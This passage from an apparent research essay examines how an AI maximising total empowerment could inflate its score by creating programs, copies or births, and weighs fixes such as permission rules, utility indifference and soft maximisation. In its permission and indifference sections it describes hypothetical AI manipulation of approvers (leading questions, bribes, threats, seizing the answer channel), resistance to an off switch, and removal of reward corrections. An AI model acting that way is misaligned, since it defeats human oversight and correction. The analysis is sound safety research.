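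An AI with an unavoidable list would have no such reason. Suppose depletion gives 8 billion listed people an extra 0.1 bits each and leaves everyone born after the first two centuries with 5 bits instead of 15. The score rises by 800 million bits because it leaves out the later loss.

Some philosophers, including David Heyd and David Boonin, accept that we may create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a much better one. According to the encyclopedia, this is easiest to accept for private choices. Few of us think our parents acted wrongly by having us instead of seeking partners with better genes. Such a choice is much harder to accept from a system that sets resource policy for everybody.

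Parfit also compares two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. One treats a condition in pregnant women that would disable the child. The other detects a condition in women planning to conceive that would cause the same disability but disappears if they wait two months. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability instead of 1,000 with it. The pregnancy programme would cure children who would be born anyway, while the other would lead to different children being born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. If the disability reduced a child's empowerment by 2 bits, an AI using the unavoidable list would value the pregnancy programme at 2,000 bits a year and the other at zero.

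#### Counting a couple's next child, whoever it is

A designer could make one entry in the list stand for a couple's next child, whichever child that turned out to be. Thornley calls person-affecting views "wide" if they pair up different people in this way and "narrow" if they don't. The wide version values Parfit's two programmes equally, but it also gives the AI a reason to choose who is born. Parfit thinks it would be better if a 14-year-old girl waited several years and had a different child, to whom she could give a better start. An AI with paired entries would press every couple to wait, or to pick another embryo, whenever it expected the replacement to have more bits of empowerment.

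Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that neither version works, and the case against narrow views has three options. We can create Amy with a barely good life at level 1, or Bobby with a wonderful life at level 100, or both of them at level 10. If only the first two options are available, narrow views allow either. Once the third is available, they have to accept one of three odd verdicts:

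- We may still create Amy alone at level 1, although the third option is better for her and gives Bobby a good life as well.
- We may create both, although that drops Bobby from 100 to 10.
- We must create Bobby alone, so that adding an option we shouldn't take has made a permitted one wrong.

An AI with an unavoidable list would score all three options at zero, since neither Amy nor Bobby is certain to exist, so it would not object to the first two verdicts. Wide views have a problem when choices come one after another. Whether we may create Amy can then depend on whether we could have had a happier child many years earlier, or on whether we carry out the choice by pulling one lever or two.

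The AI could count everyone who will in fact exist, as a view called actualism suggests. This avoids asking what the AI could have done, but it makes the list depend on the decision it is supposed to guide. Suppose the AI counts software and could create 1,000 one-bit programs, which would reduce existing people's empowerment by 500 bits. If it creates the programs, they count, so creating them was better by 500 bits. If it doesn't, they never exist and don't count, so refraining was better by 500 bits. Whichever option the AI chooses turns out to be the better one, as Thornley points out about strong forms of actualism.

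### People added once they exist

The running list always has people on it, and it protects every child from birth. Whether it removes the incentive to create people depends on how the AI scores the future. A learning system usually maximizes the total of its future scores. If each year's score covers whoever is alive that year, a child with 8 bits of empowerment each year for 60 years adds 480 to the total, the same as under the plain sum. The AI loses its reason to create people only if it scores every future year using only the people on today's list.

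An AI that does so will have different aims tomorrow. Put one tenant in the twelve-room house and suppose that a second may arrive.

| | Tenant stays alone | Second tenant arrives, six rooms each |
|---|---|---|
| Score by today's list (first tenant only) | 3.58 | 2.58 |
| Score by the list after the arrival | not applicable | 5.17 |

Today the AI would keep the second tenant out, because it foresees that once they move in, it will count them and split the rooms. If they arrive anyway, it will defend their half. The AI would then keep out a third tenant, whose arrival would reduce the first two tenants' combined empowerment by 1.17 bits.

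The AI also has a reason to stop its list from growing. If it could bind itself today to give a second tenant only one room, the first would keep eleven rooms and 3.46 bits, about 0.9 more than under an equal split. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make binding commitments because people plan better when they know what it will do. An AI with a running list would also want to make them to keep its later self from sharing with newcomers. If the commitment held, the running list would become a starting list.

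The same reasoning applies to births. Suppose that deciding whether to have a child gives each of two parents one bit for a year, and that raising the child would halve each parent's options for 18 years. If they would have the child with probability $p$, leaving them free to choose is worth $2 - 36p$ bits in total. The AI does better by preventing the birth whenever $p$ is above one in eighteen, or about 6%. In the earlier example, which used the plain sum, the AI would force a birth on a couple who were less than 75% likely to choose one. The calculation leaves out the power that parents gain from their children. Cannell notes that children are usually on their parents' side and can help them live longer. If that help outweighed the cost of raising the child, the AI would favor the birth because it would increase the parents' power.

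Narveson accepted something close to this result for human societies. In 1967 he suggested that people have a duty not to have children who would substantially reduce others' happiness, and that the public may prohibit births that would burden it. Looking back on his population papers, he wrote that by and large people should have as many children as they want and think they can handle. He could leave the decision to parents because he didn't have to add up the effects of every birth. An AI that maximizes a score has to include those effects, unless its designer adds a correction that makes it indifferent to births.

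### Who counts as human

Heitzig and Potham's objective counts only humans' empowerment, so the empowerment of programs adds nothing to the score. But the AI has to apply some test of who is human. If the objective were a plain sum of empowerment, a loose test would bring back the incentive to create agents, because each new agent that passed would add its own empowerment to the total.

| Test | What else passes it | How an AI could add to the list |
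|---|---|---|
| Grew from a human egg and sperm | Embryos with edited genes | Edit for people who need few resources |
| Has a human parent | Descendants after many rounds of editing | Let small edits accumulate |
| Continues a human mind | Uploads and their copies | Copy one upload many times |
| Behaves like a human | Chatbots trained on human writing | Run more chatbots |

Parfit describes the Origin View, on which a person could not have grown from a different pair of cells. An edited embryo still grew from its own two cells, so on this view editing doesn't replace it with somebody else. That seems right when parents have an inherited disease corrected in their child. But an AI could also edit embryos so that the adults eat less or mature sooner. The earlier calculation with upkeep implies that it would then create more people with fewer options each.

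A rule that counts any child of a human as human doesn't limit how much descendants can change through repeated genome edits. People and chimpanzees differ in about 1.2% of the DNA letters that can be lined up between them, so editing a tenth of a percent per generation could produce a difference that large in twelve generations. A strict rule against edited genomes would prevent this, but it would also exclude real people, such as the twins with edited genomes born in China in 2018. An AI that counted only humans under that rule could then take resources from them.

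Uploads, which don't exist yet, are software that continues a particular person's mind. Cannell expects an AI that empowers people to favour uploads, even to the point of reducing the biological population, which he sees as continuing a trend among educated and wealthy people. If the test excludes uploads, the AI scores a person who uploads as if they had died, so it has a reason to prevent uploading. If the test includes them, the AI can raise its score by running more copies, since an upload can be copied as easily as any other software.

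Even the starting list, which names particular people and needs no general definition of a human, fails when people can be copied. Thornley adapts a case from Parfit in which surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character. Counting only one of them as extra would be arbitrary. If both count as extra, an AI using the starting list would treat a successful division as Anna's death. If neither does, everybody on the list can multiply without limit. One result, which Thornley calls Repugnant Fission, is that a world where everybody has a wonderful life is worse than one where each person has divided into many people whose lives are barely worth living.

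A pool of a million options gave Anna 20 bits of empowerment. An AI that counted all of her successors would divide that pool among about 368,000 copies of her, each with 1.44 bits. The total would be 531,000 bits, the same as for 368,000 programs, even though the list names only Anna. Upkeep would lower these figures, as it did for programs.

Splitting one person's weight equally among their copies removes the gain from making copies, because the score then depends on the copies' average power. Thornley rejects this approach for welfare, using an example in which Anna has a life with welfare 80 if nobody divides her.

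| Choice | Anna before division | Lefty | Righty | Total at half weight each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Unequal division | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Equal division | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

Half weights favour not dividing, but Thornley argues that the unequal division is better for Anna. If only Lefty survived, she would have a total of 100, and it is hard to see how Righty's existence could make her worse off. The equal division is better still, since it has a higher total and less inequality. A designer might accept the loss from not dividing to keep the AI from multiplying people. But averaging over copies, like averaging over people, rewards deleting the weaker ones. If one copy has 20 bits and another has 4, deleting the second raises the person's average from 12 to 20.

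In practice, a trained model would probably determine who counts, as it would for most features of the world. Cannell thinks agency is a general concept and relatively easy to recognize. One of his commenters doubts that everyday concepts extend so well, and says he has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. A model that has learned from ordinary people has no clear basis for classifying a half-edited embryo or the thousandth copy of an upload. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, leading to wishful thinking. A model of who is human could go wrong in the same way. If the score is a sum over agents, each thing wrongly counted as human raises it, so an AI searching for the highest total would find whatever counts as human and is easiest to make, and make as many as it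 could.

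## Keeping the size of the population out of the AI's hands

A designer who can't find a list without gaps could leave the list as it is and stop the AI from deciding who joins it. For example, the designer could forbid the AI to create agents without permission, or change the score so that the AI gains nothing by creating them. The figures in bits below are calculated from published formulas and are not results from the works named.

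### Requiring permission

An outright ban on new agents would stop the AI from filling a gigabyte with 20-bit programs, but it would also stop the AI from building a second robot to fetch the key sooner. Large software systems start and stop small programs all the time, so a ban on every new program would leave the AI unable to do much. A more practical rule would exempt tools and require human permission to create any agent whose empowerment would count in the score.

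That rule doesn't remove the AI's incentive to add people. If the couple in the earlier example are 50% likely to choose a child, leaving them alone is worth 6 bits under the plain sum and forcing the birth is worth 8. But if the AI persuades them until they are 90% likely, it expects 2 + 8 × 0.9 = 9.2 bits. Persuasion is worth more than force because the couple could still say no, so they keep both their bits. The permission rule therefore doesn't lower the total this AI can expect. Effective empowerment counts a choice for less when people are almost certain to choose one way, but an AI using it would still persuade the couple until they were about 94% likely to choose a child.

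Subsidies have a similar effect. If the AI takes 1,000 options from each of 1,000 people who have a million, total empowerment falls by about 1.4 bits. If it then offers the proceeds to the couple and their chance of having a child rises by more than 17 percentage points, the total goes up overall, even without counting the couple's own gain.

The AI can also raise the number of births without contacting any parents. Suppose one housing plan would give 10 million residents an extra 0.1 bits each, a million bits in all. Another would give the residents no extra bits, but it would make larger flats cheaper and so lead to 200,000 extra births worth 1.6 million bits. The AI chooses the second plan, and it doesn't have to ask permission because it hasn't created anybody itself. A designer could extend the permission rule to every action that changes the number of births, but that would cover almost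 every large action.

When the AI must ask for approval, it can choose whom to ask and how. If each official approves one request in ten and the AI may ask ten officials, it gets approval about 65% of the time. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists subtler methods for an AI that learns its values from people's answers. It could wait until people are tired, use ambiguous words, ask leading questions, or describe a hypothetical case that tends to produce the answer it wants. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

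An AI may also prefer not to ask. Armstrong imagines one that is evenly split on whether it should value cakes or deaths, and that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It predicts that people would tell it to value cakes. If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it will still give deaths half the weight, so it will cause three deaths and expect to score 1.5. He would require that no action, including the choice of question, changes what the AI expects the answer to be, given any fact it might learn. An AI that met this condition could not improve its chances of a favorable answer by picking a friendlier official.

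Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot with a similar problem. Its job is to give wristbands at the door of a concert to guests who are old enough to drink, and later to serve drinks at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. A human checks 1% of guests, and the robot loses a point for each mistake the human finds. Giving everybody a wristband earns 0.99 points per guest on average, while giving them only to guests who look old enough earns about 0.50. For the same reason, an AI that maximizes total empowerment would add agents to the population it counts.

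One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's solutions replaces "has a wristband" in the robot's reward with "would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". The robot can't influence this, so it stops giving wristbands to guests it believes are too young. A designer could likewise count a newcomer only if people would have approved it had the AI never raised the subject. The AI would then gain nothing by lobbying. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the method doesn't work for designers who want people to control the agent in the actual world. Even if people refused a request, the AI would count the newcomer as long as its model predicted that they would have agreed if left alone. The AI would also gain from any newcomer that people would have approved anyway.

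### Subtracting what the newcomer adds

An AI that gains nothing from a newcomer has no reason to lobby for one. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, worked out how to remove such a gain for a different purpose. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI would normally try to disable the detonator first, but not if its score were just as high when the explosives went off. His method changes the score only in worlds $\omega$ where the event happens:

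$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Here $u$ is the original score, $v$ is the adjusted one, and $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ are the scores the AI expects, given everything that has happened up to that point, if the event happens and if it doesn't. After the adjustment the two expectations are equal, so the AI has no reason to make the event more or less likely. The event could be a birth or the launch of a new program.

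Armstrong and O'Rourke adapt the idea for an agent that switches from one score, $R$, to another, $R'$. At the switch it receives a single correction:

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R', \pi_A).$$

$V^*(R)$ is the best the agent could do from then on by the old score, and $V(R', \pi_A)$ is the new score it expects under its own policy, $\pi_A$. Such an agent provably does the best it can by the old score before the switch and by the new score afterwards. For total empowerment, $R$ would count only today's agents, and $R'$ would also count the new one.

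A third, simpler correction subtracts only the newcomer's own bits. The table applies all three corrections to the twelve-room house and to the couple. In the house, the AI splits the rooms if a second tenant arrives. In the couple's case, the child has 8 bits a year for 60 years, and each parent loses one bit a year for 18 years.

| Correction | Change in score if a second tenant moves in | Change in score if the couple has a child |
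|---|---|---|
| None | +1.58 | +444 |
| Subtract the newcomer's bits | −1 | −36 |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke's | 0 | −36 |
| Armstrong's 2010 formula | 0 | 0 |

If the AI subtracts only the newcomer's bits, it still counts everybody else's losses from the newcomer's arrival. It would keep the tenant out and prevent the birth, as it did with the running list. Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction cancels the first tenant's loss because that loss comes from the AI's own decision to split the rooms. It doesn't cancel the parents' loss, because a child takes up their time whatever the AI does. Only the 2010 formula makes the AI neutral in both cases.

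All three corrections depend on how the AI estimates the newcomer's future. Suppose a program starts with 1 bit of empowerment, the AI subtracts 1, and the AI then gives the program enough memory for 20 bits. The AI has gained 19 bits, or 7.6 billion if it does this 400 million times. Ordinary births have the same loophole, because a newborn controls almost nothing. A correction based on its power at birth subtracts almost nothing, and the AI keeps nearly all the gain as the child grows up.

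Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula closes the loophole by subtracting the value expected under the agent's own policy. If the AI plans to give the program 20 bits, the formula subtracts 20. This only works if the forecast is accurate. If the AI's estimates are 5% too low, it gains one bit for each 20-bit program, or 400 million bits if it divides the gigabyte among such programs.

The better correction has a serious drawback. The AI gains nothing by preparing for a child before it is born, because any preparation that would make the child more powerful raises the subtraction by the same amount. It would have no reason to train teachers for children not yet conceived unless their parents benefited. In Parfit's case of the community that can deplete its resources, the AI would choose depletion, as it did with the unavoidable list. A designer could restore the motive to prepare by subtracting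 a fixed amount, say 8 bits, for any child whatever the AI does. But that is a critical level of 8, so the AI would again gain from creating any agent, however weak at first, that it could raise above 8 bits.

The correction may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it from its own reward, so the agent has no incentive to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount to make the correction more stable. If the AI subtracted 99%, it would keep 1% of what each newcomer adds. The gigabyte of programs would then add 80 million bits to its reward, as much as giving 4 million people 20 bits each.

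*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on robots that learn a person's goals by working with them, finds two related failures in a simple version of indifference, in which a robot that reaches its off switch receives what it would have expected from that point on. The robot may still gain by avoiding the switch, and it has no reason to build the same switch into its helpers. An AI whose score corrects for new agents might similarly look for ways to add agents that the correction misses, or build a helper that lacks the correction and creates agents freely. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to keep its indifference when it changed its own code, but warned that this is "not automatically true".

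Indifference methods also work best for events the AI can't control. Armstrong recommends tying indifference to something like a quantum measurement, partly because the formula can require dividing zero by zero if the AI learns in advance that one outcome is impossible. But an AI has many ways to make a particular birth impossible or certain.

### Choosing less sharply

Soft maximization keeps the same score but makes the AI pursue it less single-mindedly. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's expected score in bits and $\beta$ is the degree of maximization. They describe the choice of $\beta$ as a trade-off, because the AI too often takes actions that the metric correctly rates as disempowering if $\beta$ is too low, and seeks out actions that seem empowering only because the metric or the model is wrong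 if $\beta$ is too high.

Creating agents to raise total empowerment is an action of the second kind, so a low $\beta$ should help. The table shows the ratio of how often the AI would create agents to how often it would do something else, depending on how much more creating agents would add to the total.

| Advantage of creating agents | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
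| 1 bit | 2 | 1.07 | 1.0007 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 2 | 1.007 |
| 20 bits | about a million | 4 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 bits | about $10^{301}$ | about $10^{30}$ | 2 |

The gigabyte of programs has an advantage of 8 billion bits. To bring the odds of creating them down to 2 to 1, the designer would have to set $\beta$ to one eight-billionth. The AI would then be almost as likely to leave a person with no options as to give them a million, since 20 bits would shift the odds by less than two parts in a billion. Any $\beta$ low enough to keep the AI from strongly favoring the programs would also make it nearly indifferent to helping people.

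The earlier version of the policy, in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, uses a power of the score instead of an exponential. If the score is total empowerment, adding the gigabyte to a population of 1,000 people with 20 bits each multiplies it by about 400,000. At $\beta = 1$, the odds in favor of adding it are therefore about 400,000 to 1, which is much lower than with the exponential but still close to certainty. At $\beta = 5$, the value in the paper's experiment, the odds are about $10^{28}$ to 1.

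The number of available actions also matters. If there are a thousand ways to write a useless program and one way to open a door, an AI with $\beta = 0$ writes a program a thousand times as often as it opens the door. Small probabilities also add up over many choices. If opening the door is 10 bits better than writing a program, an AI with $\beta = 1$ that makes this choice every second will still write about ten programs in three hours, and the programs stay until somebody deletes them.

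### A floor instead of a target

An AI that has no reason to raise the total has no reason to create agents for it. Heitzig and Potham mention that the AI could spend its effort assisting whoever it works for and use long-run power only as a limit on what it may do. In one version, an action in state $s$ is permissible if

$$\mathbb{E}\left(-2^{-L(s')}\right) \;\ge\; \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r},$$

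where $s'$ is the state after the action, $P$ is people's combined power at present, $L$ is their long-run power, $\gamma_r$ is the discount factor, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the score penalizes power that varies over time. The right side is the value of keeping power at today's level forever. They warn that a related version, which forbids any fall in $L$, might leave the AI with no permissible action.

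If the floor applies to total empowerment, an AI whose employer wants something harmful could make up for the harm by creating new agents, much as a company buys carbon offsets. Taking every option from 1,000 people with 20 bits each removes 20,000 bits. Creating a thousand of the smallest programs, which need 2.5 kilobytes in total, would restore the sum. Offsetting the same loss for all 8 billion people would take 20 gigabytes. If each program also needs 64 bytes of working memory, the total is about 530 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

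A floor on the sum can also push the AI to create agents that it has no other use for. If a village of 1,000 people with 20 bits each loses ten people a year to old age and has no births, its total falls by 200 bits a year. To stay above the floor, the AI must encourage births, write programs or empower the remaining villagers. Ten new programs with 20 bits each would make up for a year's deaths.

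Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse rule avoids these offsets because a newcomer never raises the score under it. But if the AI counts only living people, a birth can push the score below the floor. The village's score is 10.03, and a child who will have 8 bits lowers it to 7.68. Even making all the other villagers all-powerful would then raise it only to 8. The AI must therefore prevent the birth if it can, and if it can't, it has no permissible action.

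After a birth, the floor is too low to protect anybody. The rule sets the floor by current power, and a newborn with no control lowers the village's score to about 0. By the time the child has 8 bits, the AI could have cut each of the other villagers from a million options to about a thousand and still be above the floor set on the day of the birth.

A separate floor on each existing person's power would stop the AI from offsetting anyone's loss by creating new agents. It would also forbid nearly every action. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of lowering any given person's power, it will lower the power of about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. The designer would therefore have to decide how much loss to tolerate, and for whom.

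### Rules that copying cannot exploit

Voting theorists have a similar problem when somebody adds near-duplicates of a candidate to a ballot. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. Under the Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, so A wins by 60 to 40. If somebody then adds a copy of B that every voter ranks just below the original, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

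Independence of clones, a voting criterion that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, requires that adding copies of a candidate not change whether that candidate's group wins, or which other candidate wins if it loses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies the criterion to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It cites a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, which notes that current methods implicitly use the Borda count and that chatbot answers are often very similar to each other. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* also gives cases in which standard training algorithms are not robust even to approximate copies. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) makes a similar point about whole models, which developers can easily copy and slightly alter.

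Voting rules that are independent of clones protect an election from cloned candidates, but total empowerment is vulnerable to extra agents, who are more like voters. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* points out that two extremists from opposite sides count as clones if every voter ranks both at the bottom. Nobody ranks the agents in an empowerment score, so a designer would need another test for copies, and a thousand copies of one AI, each given a different opening sentence, might pass that test as different agents.

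The closer equivalent is a false-name-proof rule, under which nobody gains by taking part under several identities. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues developed the idea for internet auctions, where a bidder can easily open several accounts. The requirement severely limits voting rules. In 2008 Conitzer showed that, for two options treated alike, the best such rule picks an option if everybody wants it and otherwise tosses a coin. The rule can't depend on how many votes each option gets, because anybody could add votes under false names.

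An empowerment score that ignored how many agents have each level of power could depend only on which levels exist, such as the lowest or the highest. It would give the AI no reason to make a thousand copies of a program, or to help a million people instead of one if the lowest level were the same either way.

A less drastic rule splits one unit of weight among a person's copies, as with Anna. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this for elections, where people who could duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with their duplicates. If the rule covered everything an agent creates, programs written by the AI would share the AI's own weight. If the score doesn't count the AI, that weight is zero, and the gigabyte of programs would add nothing to the score.

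Weight sharing is harder to apply to human births. If each child receives a new unit of weight, the AI has the same reason to encourage births as before. If children share their parents' weight, a couple with 10 bits of empowerment each and a child with 8 would have two units among three people, so the family's contribution to the total would fall from 20 bits to 18.7. The AI would discourage the birth unless it expected the child to have more than 10 bits. Weight sharing is therefore most useful for limiting the creation of software agents, which an AI could multiply fastest.

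### Laws and proposals

A designer could also rely on governments to limit how many agents an AI creates, but no country appears to have a law restricting how many AI systems a company may run. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, but neither law limits their number. Governments have already limited the creation of humans. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits reproductive cloning, and China enforced a quota on births from 1980 to 2015, in part through forced abortions and sterilizations.

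The best-known proposal for software is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's 2021 call for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to produce artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He worried mainly that developers might create suffering on an enormous scale before anybody understood how to recognize it. No government appears to have adopted the proposal. The moratorium would cover a system that might feel something, but presumably not a 20-bit program. An AI that maximizes total empowerment would have reason to create such programs first because they take the fewest resources.

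Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue for regulating the reproduction of digital minds, though they offer their proposals "very tentatively". They write that if anybody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. With digital minds, a universal basic income would need limits on reproduction much sooner than it does with humans. They also think companies and states might create minds without the sympathy parents usually have for their children, so the law should prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives. If somebody makes illegal copies, the law might limit the copies' political power to discourage further copying.

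Enforcement would require inspecting private computers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running digital minds. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. This might work for large models, which need specialized chips, but it would be much harder for small programs, which can run on a phone.

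Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what societies would do if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect that governments would restrict births to protect the welfare system, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or by issuing a fixed number of permits. They acknowledge that such limits on humans would infringe reproductive liberty, but argue that if people would accept them for humans who could reproduce this way, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

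A bond would discourage an AI from creating agents with expensive needs, such as children, but the bond for 400 million of the smallest programs would be only the price of a gigabyte of memory. Permits would limit the number of programs regardless of their cost. An AI with one permit could still use the whole gigabyte for a single program with 8 billion bits, unless the permit also limited how much the program could control.
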